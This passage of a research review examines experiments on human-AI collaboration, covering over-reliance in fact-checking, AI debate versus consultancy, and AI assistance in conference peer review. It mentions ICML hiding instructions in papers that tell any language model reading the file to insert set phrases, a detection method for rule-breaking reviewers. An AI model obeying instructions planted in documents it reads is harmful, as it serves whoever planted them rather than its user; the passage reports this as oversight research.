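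It is also hard to say exactly which displays cause over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence did significantly worse than unassisted raters, with an effect of −0.356 on the statistical model's scale (p = 0.042). Another display had nearly the same effect (−0.343) but did not meet the conventional threshold for significance, so the researchers classed it as causing no significant over-reliance. The harm from showing the reasoning and verdicts together is much clearer, since it was about twice as large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

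Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for raters who got at least 80 per cent right. Unassisted raters were more accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong with the bonus (67.1 per cent) than without it (61.4 per cent), perhaps because they tried harder on difficult cases. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on the AI. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people rejected more wrong advice when they received both money and feedback. Jain and colleagues' raters got no feedback on each answer, which may explain the difference, though the tasks were also very different.

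With the bonus, raters who saw quoted evidence were right 72.4 per cent of the time and unassisted raters 68.9 per cent. This gap was smaller than in the original comparison and no longer significant.

### Where the 91.3 per cent comes from

The study's highest accuracy, 91.3 per cent, came from hybridization in which the people judging the uncertain sentences had the quoted evidence. Hybridization with unassisted people reached 89.3 per cent. Some of the two-point difference may come from practice rather than the evidence. The unassisted people came from the first wave, while the assisted people took part after the second wave, in an extra round open to everyone who had worked on the task before.

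The third wave offers a better comparison because Jain and colleagues ran its assisted and unassisted conditions at the same time. The table shows accuracy on all 1,918 sentences when the AI decides the high-confidence cases and a majority vote among people decides the other 280.

| Round | Help for the people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | None | 89.3% |
| Extra round after the second wave | Quoted evidence | 91.3% |
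| Third wave | None | 90.3% |
| Third wave | Quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave | Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

In the third wave, the evidence added only 0.2 points. Every row is higher than the AI's 87.7 per cent, so the study still supports complementarity through hybridization, but it gives much less support to the claim that showing people evidence improves hybridization by two points. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably raised the hybrid scores a little.

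Individuals' accuracy without assistance on all the sentences rose from 75.1 per cent in the first wave to 82.7 in the third. On the 280 uncertain sentences, it rose from 67.3 per cent in the second wave to 74.1 in the third, a slightly larger gain than the evidence display had produced. Evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy on these sentences, and people who saw the fullest display scored 70.0 per cent, significantly worse than those with no help.

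The later unassisted scores come closer to measuring people's own ability than the assisted scores do, since nothing the AI wrote was on the screen. But raters were not randomly assigned to practise. Weaker raters may have dropped out, and some of those who stayed had also fact-checked for other teams. Many had used the assistant in earlier rounds, so the study can't show whether they learned from the assistant's evidence or from repeating the task.

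### Wrong verdicts with sound evidence

Jain and colleagues sorted cases by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but they note that the rest of its output may not have been equally right or wrong. For example, an assistant might quote a textbook's correct condition for a limit function to be continuous, but call the proof valid even though Lemma 2 doesn't meet that condition. A reviewer who reads only the quotation could then find the error. The experiment would count this as a right answer despite a wrong AI verdict, even though the AI's quotation helped the reviewer.

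The 64.0 per cent in the evidence row may therefore show that people can recognise misleading evidence, or that the evidence often wasn't misleading. An experimenter could find out by having experts judge each quotation separately from the verdict, or by replacing some quotations with ones that point to the wrong answer and seeing whether raters notice.

### Showing people only a probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a second fact-checking experiment, in which participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, but no explanation. The estimates came from GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted them to match how often such statements were true, so that about 70 per cent of the statements with an estimate of 0.7 were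 true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and saw the correct answer after each statement.

The three economists wanted to know when to show people the AI's estimate, when to show only part of it, and when to let the AI decide alone. There are too many possible arrangements to test each one, but they argue that it is enough to measure one function, V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the estimate x. The AI's verdict is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). If V(x) is higher than that, the person should decide, and otherwise the AI should.

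In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements. They were right about 62 per cent of the time when the estimate was 0.5, where following the AI would be no better than tossing a coin. When the estimate was 0.81, they were right about 79 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the AI. Participants did better than the AI for estimates between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range.

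V also determines how precise the information should be. The measured curve was convex, lowest near the middle and rising on both sides. Suppose half the statements have an estimate of 0.24 and half 0.81. People who see these estimates will be right about 73 per cent of the time on the first half and 79 per cent on the second, or 76 per cent on average. If they learn only that the average estimate is 0.525, they will be right about 63 per cent of the time. With a convex curve, a vaguer message never makes people more accurate on average than the exact estimate, so the best policy was to show the exact estimate for every statement they had to decide.

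The second stage tested these predictions on new participants, who judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides without the AI's estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Person decides after seeing the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Person decides after seeing one of three average estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
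| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, person sees its estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were close, though people without the estimate did somewhat better than predicted. The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a person sees, but statements on which the AI was confident were also a little easier for people who didn't see its estimate.

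Showing people the AI's estimate raised their accuracy by 3.4 points, which is augmentation, but left them below the AI's own 73.3 per cent. The best policy beat the AI alone by letting it decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimate on those remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. An estimate near 0.5 gives a person almost no information, but an uncertain AI may still have found a useful quotation. This may be why evidence helped the inexperienced fact-checkers with uncertain cases in the DeepMind study.

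People also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's estimate was 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this drop in effort made people's own information only slightly less reliable. Overconfidence was the larger problem. Statements that participants reported as definitely false were true 29 per cent of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

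Kong and colleagues, by contrast, attributed a similar failure to follow GPT-4o in ChatBench mainly to the low weight people gave the AI. Agarwal and colleagues' explanation depends on the assumption that time spent, searches and use of outside sources capture every way the estimate changed what people found out. It also comes from an analysis they hadn't registered in advance.

The August 2026 version of the paper uses the same curve to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model that could search the web. Sol was right on 86.4 per cent of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would still send 13.9 per cent of statements to people, compared with 45.5 per cent for GPT-4o, but would be only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. If people saw Sol's estimates and decided every case, predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent. The calculation assumes,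 without a test on participants, that people would respond to a given estimate from Sol exactly as they did to the same estimate from GPT-4o. The accuracy figures also depend on imperfect labels. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

This experiment measured participants' verdicts and the probabilities they stated. Participants had no argument to evaluate, so any improvement came from using a number. The results therefore can't show whether people understood the statements better.

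### Explanations, critiques and debates

Researchers have varied the content of AI advice for years, mostly to see whether giving reasons helps people judge the advice. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found no further gain from explanations in their law-test experiment. They measured whether people chose the right answer, not whether they could explain it. From this and later work, Jain and colleagues conclude that explanations that contrast the possible answers reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

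Critiques are a more focused kind of help. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from 2024, pointed out errors in computer code that another model had written. According to the background section of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), such critiques have helped people find flaws, but critic models also report problems that don't exist. Jain and colleagues add that CriticGPT did better than individual people, and that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. These results cover the flaws people reported and don't show whether their reasoning improved.

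In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less about the subject chooses between them. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which the experimenter assigns one AI an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without making judges more accurate than they would have been alone.

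Early results depended on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues in which debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped judges under that condition. However, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges with a single consultant did worse as the consultant became stronger. Both debate experiments measured verdicts, and the debaters could pass on facts from the hidden text, so judges may have improved because they had more information, without becoming better at evaluating arguments.

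Recchia and colleagues then tested a simpler setup with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, first alone and then again after talking to a language model. The model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four questions. Before the conversation, half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

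Accuracy across both groups rose from 55 per cent to 71 per cent, still below the model's 75. People who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, those who had read both arguments did better than the others on questions the model got wrong. But they also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the researchers found no significant evidence that they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The arguments may simply have made them more reluctant to follow the model.

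The conversations contain some direct evidence of reasoning. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer after the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out a contradiction, combined information from several questions to the model, or both. In another 20, the model had later argued for the right answer, so the person could have succeeded by agreeing with it. The analysis covered only successes, and people who reached wrong answers may have questioned the model just as carefully.

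Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking to a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy could produce the joint advantage without anyone evaluating an argument. However, the lower accuracy may also have arisen because people talked longer about questions they found hard. In a second study of their own, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

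Judges' existing beliefs matter too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. They were more accurate after debates than after consultancy, and their final judgements correlated more strongly with the truth (0.41 compared with 0.20). The experiment measured changes in verdicts and confidence. Comparing debate with consultancy doesn't by itself show how people would have done without AI.

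The largest recent study, by Carro and colleagues, involved 507 people in five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate (p = 0.028) but fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

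The gain from debate may be smaller than it looks. Of the 92 people in the debate group, 38 (41.3 per cent) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6 per cent) were right after it. With two options, people who guessed again at random would on average have risen to 50 per cent, and no group answered twice without hearing from an AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the final accuracy is roughly 47 to 68 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The debate group's final accuracy also wasn't significantly higher than the consultancy group's.

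Another of the five experiments came closer to measuring what people had learned. After reading a debate about one statement, participants answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone might read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They couldn't copy the answer from either debater, but could infer it if the debate had convinced them that such aircraft had been in commercial service. Participants got 58.4 per cent of these second questions right, compared with 50.6 per cent of the questions they answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the 58.4 per cent score was not significantly better than chance, and its confidence interval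 of 49 to 67 per cent is compatible with no learning.

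## Field experiments on AI help for peer reviewers

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with known answers, and many recruited people online who could gain at most a small bonus. Large machine-learning conferences have also run experiments on their own reviewers as they judged papers awaiting a decision. The conference experiments test experts in their normal work and cover thousands of reviews. But nobody knows the right verdict on most submitted papers, so the researchers measured scores, acceptance rates, the length of reviews and other people's opinions of the reviews.

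### The ICLR 2025 trial

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. Before reviewing began in October 2024, the organisers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They planned to give AI feedback on every review in the first group, half the reviews in the second and none in the third. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

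Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting a review. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see it, and the reviewer could ignore it. The system used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 Anthropic model. Two copies of the model each read the paper and the review and wrote comments. Further copies merged the comments, removed the wrong or trivial ones and formatted the rest. Automated tests then blocked any feedback that merely praised the reviewer, repeated the review or addressed the paper's authors.

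The system was meant to make vague criticisms specific, point out passages in the paper that might already answer a reviewer's question, and discourage unprofessional remarks. Its designers did not want it to suggest new ideas. They instructed the model to ignore comments about a paper's strengths and mentions of scores. If a reviewer had wrongly written that the proof of Lemma 2 was sound, the system would not have corrected the mistake. It would have been more likely to respond to a comment such as "I am not convinced by Lemma 2" and ask the reviewer to explain why.

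The vast majority of the feedback addressed vague comments. The model rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because its instructions allowed this only when it was certain and could quote the paper.

Feedback went to 18,946 reviews. The system judged that another 2,692 of the selected reviews needed none, and the automated tests blocked the feedback on 829. Together these make up 15.7 per cent of the selected reviews. (Thakkar and colleagues give the figure as 7.9 per cent, which is the share of all reviews in the trial.)

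Reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 per cent of the control reviews. This gap slightly overstates the tool's effect, because it leaves out the reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, most of which the system had already rated good enough. Even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4 per cent, 13 points above the control group, so the feedback clearly led many people to revise.

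Researchers can estimate how much text AI feedback adds by comparing everyone they offered it with everyone they didn't, whether or not people used it (an intention-to-treat comparison). By this measure, feedback lengthened reviews by an average of 14 words. Reviews that people revised after receiving feedback grew by 80 words, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of the feedback because it leaves out reviews that people didn't revise.

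| Average number of words | Control group | Feedback group | Received feedback, did not revise | Received feedback and revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the review | 7.0 | 21.0 | 2.1 | 80.3 |
| In authors' responses to the review | 807 | 855 | 840 | 896 |
| In reviewers' replies to the authors | 110 | 116 | 115 | 129 |

### Why revisers and non-revisers are not comparable

The experiment randomly assigned reviews to the control and feedback groups, but reviewers chose whether to revise. Those who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that these reviewers were better organised and perhaps more engaged to begin with. Such reviewers might write longer replies to authors even without the feedback. Among reviewers who received feedback, those who revised went on to write replies 14 words longer than the replies of those who didn't.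 The randomly assigned groups differed by only 6 words.

Reviewers also add text when they revise without feedback. If control reviews not counted as revised grew by about 2 words, as unrevised reviews in the feedback group did, then the control group's average growth of 7 words implies that its revised reviews grew by about 54. So reviewers who revised would probably have added much of the 80 words anyway.

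The same problem affects a finding that seems to concern judgement. Before the papers' authors replied, reviewers who had revised their reviews after feedback were more likely than those who had not to lower their score for a paper's soundness and to raise their stated confidence. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign that these reviewers became more confident in their assessments. But a reviewer who reread the paper and found a mistake might have revised the review, lowered the score and felt surer of it without reading the feedback.

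The randomized comparison could understate the tool's effect if reviewers learned anything lasting from the feedback. The organisers randomized papers, so the same person could receive feedback on one review and none on another. A reviewer who learned to be more specific might then have written better control reviews too.

### Changed comments and unchanged scores

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time. All 100 pairs came from reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60 per cent of the suggestions, so the result doesn't describe the nearly three quarters of reviews that received feedback but were not revised. The researchers also didn't rate revisions from the control group, so the comparison can't show that people revised better with feedback than they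 would have without it.

In one example from the trial report, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The reviewer received AI feedback noting that the paper appeared to report results for one Llama 2 model, with a question about whether this was what they were looking for. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead, with a particular dataset. Thakkar and colleagues count this as a successful use of feedback, and the new question is more specific. The reviewer may have looked at the results and seen a real gap, or may have wanted to keep a criticism after learning that the paper had already dealt with the original one. The revised question doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the reviewer now had a higher opinion of the paper.

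Another reviewer had complained that a paper tested its approach on only one kind of visual task. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The questions made the review more useful to the authors, but the reviewer didn't have to think about anything except whether to accept them.

A reviewer of a theoretical paper originally called one of its assumptions strong but didn't explain why that was a problem. When the system prompted the reviewer for an explanation, the reviewer cited two earlier algorithms and discussed how they behave without the assumption. None of this material came from the system's feedback, though the reviewer may have known it all along and only now written it down.

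To estimate how often reviewers used suggestions, Thakkar and colleagues had Claude compare the reviews before and after revision. It identified 12,222 suggestions that reviewers had used, about 18 per cent of those they received. Its answers matched human labels for 92 per cent of the 222 suggestions checked. But the count doesn't distinguish a pasted question from a newly researched argument.

Scores changed very little. Before the authors replied, 8.1 per cent of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5 per cent of the control group. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the randomly assigned groups, either then or after the authors replied.

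The conference accepted 32.3 per cent of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8 per cent of papers with none. The difference was not significant either, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the feedback may have raised acceptance a little.

Reviewers' judgement could have improved even though average scores were similar. Suppose AI feedback leads one reviewer to recognise a false lemma and lower a score from 6 to 4, and leads another to understand a valid proof and raise a score from 4 to 6. Both scores are now more accurate, but the average is unchanged. It would also be unchanged if both reviewers had moved their scores in the wrong direction. The trial had no ground truth, so it could not distinguish these cases. It shows that a tool built to sharpen existing comments led reviewers to change their text, but provides little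 evidence about whether they judged papers better.

### What reviewers said about the feedback

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the ICLR feedback and interviewed nine of them. On a seven-point scale, the reviewers rated the feedback slightly above the midpoint for relevance (4.51) and for their willingness to use such a tool again (4.49). Their ratings of how useful and constructive it was, and of whether it had improved their reviewing, did not differ significantly from neutral.

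Forty of the 51 said they intended to revise, and 29 of the 51 (57 per cent) did, more than twice the rate in the trial. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference, and probably reached people unusually interested in the feedback. More than half of the sample were undergraduates or master's students.

Nineteen of the reviewers who revised described what they had changed. Most had added explanations or examples, made the wording clearer or given authors more concrete advice. One summed up the result as "Some language changes, but not my decisions". That fits the small effect on scores in the trial, although one person's remark may not be typical.

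Reviewers who did not revise their reviews gave several reasons. Some thought their comments were already specific enough, and one complained that the system had commented only on how they expressed their points. Another had received suggestions that overlooked the action they had already requested. One admitted it might have been laziness. A record of revisions would not distinguish reviewers who had considered the advice and rejected it from those who may hardly have read it.

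More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (rank correlation −0.30). They may have needed less help or been more stubborn, but the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Longer reviews get higher ratings

Ratings of quality have a known bias, which affects any study that uses them to judge an AI tool. At NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took one review of each of ten papers and made a longer version by hand without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in words. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

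The researchers then asked 458 people who had reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference to evaluate one of these reviews. Each person saw either the original or the padded version, chosen at random, and none of them knew that the experiment concerned length. The originals scored an average of 3.73 on a seven-point scale, and the padded versions averaged 4.29. If one person rated the original version of a review and another rated the padded one, the padded version had a 64 per cent chance of getting the higher score, with ties broken at random.

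The evaluators also rated four qualities of each review on five-point scales. Padding raised the ratings for coverage by 0.83 points, constructiveness by 0.37, support for claims by 0.31 and demonstrated understanding of the paper by 0.25. The researchers added the padding, so the last rating rose without any change in the original reviewers' understanding. Evaluators therefore can't reliably measure a reviewer's understanding by reading the review, even when they are asked to rate it directly.

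Length probably explains some, but not all, of the 89 per cent preference for revised reviews at ICLR. Those revisions typically added far fewer words than the padding Goldberg and colleagues used, yet the preference was much stronger. However, the two researchers at ICLR saw both versions of each review, which makes any difference easier to notice than when people see only one.

Authors are even less reliable judges of reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of reviews in which the same author had received one recommendation to accept a paper and one to reject it. The reviews in each pair were similar in length, and other evaluators considered them similarly good, but authors rated the favourable ones 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale.

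### Two AI policies at ICML 2026

While ICLR gave reviewers one particular tool, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested letting them use language models of their choice. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper, read related work and polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses, suggest points for the review or draft the review.

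The researchers randomized both papers and reviewers. They switched a random tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy to the conservative one. They also randomly assigned reviewers who were willing to work under either policy and whose papers all allowed the permissive one, placing 1,008 under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive policy. They then compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper for the 940 papers reviewed by both groups.

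| Outcome | Papers under the conservative policy | Papers under the permissive policy | Difference between reviewers of the same paper (permissive minus conservative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |
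| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |

Scores, confidence and decisions were almost identical across policies. The comparison within papers rules out a difference in average scores of more than about 0.07 points in either direction, which is much better evidence of similar scores than a non-significant result alone. Reviews were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer under the permissive policy.

Area chairs rated the reviews of papers under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher. After the researchers adjusted for review length, the difference fell to 0.04. This adjustment can't show whether area chairs rewarded length itself or useful detail that takes more words, but Goldberg and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible that they rewarded length itself. The comparison between reviewers of the same paper showed no difference in quality. Its interval, −0.112 to 0.097, includes a gain of 0.08, so the two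 results don't conflict.

### A test of rules that many reviewers broke

The ICML trial tested policies, and many reviewers did not follow them. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted to using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

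The conference had also hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers under the conservative policy. These instructed any language model given the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. This method caught about 1.5 per cent of the reviews written under that policy, and ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the ban. The survey suggests that most violations went undetected.

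If a policy changes only some people's behaviour, its effect will be smaller than the effect of AI use. A rough correction is to divide the difference in results by the difference in use. In the survey, 91.5 per cent of respondents under the permissive policy and 22.5 per cent under the conservative one reported using a model, a difference of 69 percentage points. The experiment rules out a policy effect on average scores of more than about 0.07 points, so with this correction it would rule out an effect of AI use of more than about 0.1 points.

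A program that detects AI-written text suggests a smaller gap in AI use. It classified 48.2 per cent of a sample of reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the conservative policy as written by humans, compared with 35.4 per cent under the permissive policy. With this gap of 13 points, the same calculation would allow an effect of just over half a point. Neither figure measures use well, because people may not answer surveys frankly, and a detector can mistake polished human text for AI writing and can't detect whether someone used a model only to understand a paper. The evidence that the policies had almost no effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the effect of using AI.

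Even with perfect compliance, the trial could not have answered the main question about judgement, because the permissive policy forbade reviewers to ask AI for an evaluation. A reviewer who followed it could have asked a model to explain Lemma 2 but not whether the proof was flawed. Among respondents under the permissive policy, 14.8 per cent had nevertheless used a model to identify strengths or weaknesses, and 40.7 per cent had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. The researchers did not randomly assign these uses, so the trial can't isolate their effects.

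Reviewers who used language models thought they had gained more than the trial detected. In the survey, 76.2 per cent of them reported better reviews and 57.2 per cent reported greater confidence in their evaluations, while the randomized comparisons showed almost no difference in confidence and at most a small one in quality. Survey respondents may have been unusual, and breaches of the policies would have hidden part of any real benefit. Still, Kim and colleagues warn that people often overestimate how much AI has helped them. The 83.7 per cent of these reviewers who said they had checked AI output very or extremely carefully may likewise have overestimated their care.

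Many (76.3 per cent) also reported saving time, but neither randomized comparison measured this. If they did write equally good reviews in less time, a conference might value that even if nobody's judgement had improved.

### Putting the assistant inside the reviewing system

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment comes closer to testing how AI affects reviewers' evaluations of papers. For each paper, it randomly gives reviewers no AI, open-ended access or more structured access. The same reviewer may therefore work both with and without AI, which helps separate the effect of the assistant from differences in skill. But reviewers could apply something they learned from the assistant to a paper they review without it, which would make the conditions look more alike.

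NeurIPS built its own interface for the experiment, so researchers could use the logs to check whether a criticism first appeared in the reviewer's message or in the model's reply. The ICML researchers had no such record. But NeurIPS reviewers assigned to work without AI could still open another chatbot, and the experiment includes only reviewers who agreed to take part and papers whose authors also agreed. The organisers' announcement describes the design and gives no results.

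The area chairs who rate the reviews don't know which reviewers had AI help, but they may recognise the model's style or favour longer reviews. If the reviews in one of the AI conditions are longer and better rated, the organisers will have to show that the ratings reflect more than length.

### AI reviews for every paper at AAAI-26

For its 2026 conference, AAAI went further and gave reviewers an AI's own evaluation of each paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The system assessed matters such as correctness, experiments and significance separately, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and rewrote its draft, but gave no score or recommendation. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost less than a dollar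 per paper.

Authors and committee members gave 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey. On average, they rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three criteria, judging them more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

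The comparison of AI and human reviews is not entirely fair. Authors supplied about 65 per cent of the ratings of human reviews but only 29 per cent of the ratings of AI reviews. Because authors preferred AI more strongly than committee members did, this imbalance could affect the overall averages. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors give lower ratings to reviews that recommend rejection, and the AI reviews never made a recommendation. Some respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, but length may have raised ratings here as well.

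In the survey, only 13.8 per cent of committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6 per cent disagreed. But 46.6 per cent agreed that it had found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching. If the same people answered both questions, at least 32 per cent of them agreed that the AI review had found such concerns but not that it had changed their view of the paper.

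The reviewers who reported no change may have ignored the AI, or considered its point and decided, perhaps rightly, that it didn't matter much. Some may have been influenced without noticing. The 13.8 per cent who did report a change may have changed their minds for the worse. AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so there was no control group to show what reviewers would have thought without the AI.

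Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors they had planted in published papers, and it caught 64 per cent of them. The test covered only the AI working alone, so it doesn't show whether people who read its reviews would have caught more errors themselves.

### The dispute over deployment

Conferences disagree about how much of this evidence they need before adopting such systems. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI systems should not write reviews. They set two minimum conditions. An AI system must not reduce the variety of opinions in peer review, and authors must not be able to raise its scores without improving their science. Even if a system met both conditions, they would not consider it ready to replace people until the research community had settled who is accountable for mistakes and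 how to check that automation improves decisions.

To test for variety, the researchers measured how similar reviews of different papers were in wording and meaning. They used 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, of which a detection program had labelled 21 per cent as fully AI-generated. The reviews labelled as AI-generated resembled one another slightly more than the other reviews did (0.486 compared with 0.467, where 1 means identical). The difference was larger in a separate simulation with 60 papers, where AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews.

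Similarity isn't always a fault, since three good reviewers should all notice a false lemma. But some of it plainly came from stock phrases. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in one AI model's reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while no phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1 per cent of papers. If several reviewers take their criticisms from the same model, an area chair may count one opinion several times. Kong and colleagues modelled this kind of double counting for a single person and an AI.

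In the other condition, Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers and submitted the rewrites to AI reviewers. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, although the researchers had intended no change to the scientific content. Some papers may have become clearer and deserved a slightly higher mark for presentation. But the result still suggests that AI reviewers, like the people who rated padded reviews, can mistake a change in the text for a change in its substance.

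In the same study, human scores predicted ICLR's final decisions better than the scores in AI-generated reviews did. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the human scores had helped to shape those decisions. The people who made the decisions had read the reviews and scores, most of which came from humans.

Supporters of deployment first cite the workload. Submissions to AAAI doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the conference needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times as many as the year before. Biswas and colleagues present the AI review as extra help for overburdened reviewers, since it replaced no one. This design also limits the problems that Baumann and colleagues describe, because each paper gets only one AI review alongside at least two human opinions, and the AI gives no score for authors to try to raise. Human reviewers could still copy the AI's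 points, and authors could still write to please it.

A conference that waits for better evidence about AI will meanwhile continue to rely on human reviewing, which is not very reliable. Thakkar and colleagues note that when two separate committees judged the same papers at NeurIPS in 2014, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions.

Others argue that reviewers will use AI regardless of the rules. In the ICML survey, some respondents objected that restrictions nobody can enforce "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others wanted a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand. When Kim and colleagues asked about a trial of labelled AI reviews, 53.9 per cent of respondents supported some form of it and 29.9 per cent opposed it. Baumann and colleagues cite another survey in which 56 per cent of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official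 AI reviews. Respondents to the two surveys answered different questions, and people can reasonably support a trial of something they would not yet adopt.

A future trial could directly test how AI reviews affect human reviewers' judgement. A conference could randomly withhold the AI review from half of its papers and compare how human reviewers scored the two halves. Planting a flaw in some of the papers would show whether any changes in scores made them more accurate.

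## Separating better judgement from better wording

The conference trials judged reviews mostly by other people's opinions of them, and padding alone can make people think better of a review. Researchers who want to know whether help improved a reviewer's judgement can ask for answers with little prose, plant flaws in the papers, add groups that get only part of the help, or remove differences in style before anyone grades the reviews. They usually need more than one of these methods, because with any single method, results can improve without better judgement.

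### Answers with little prose to polish

When reviewers judge a proof by ticking "valid" or "invalid", better wording can't improve their answers. If reviewers with an assistant tick the right box more often, something other than their prose has changed. But they may have taken the verdict from the assistant, and if half the proofs are valid, a reviewer who guesses will be right about half the time.

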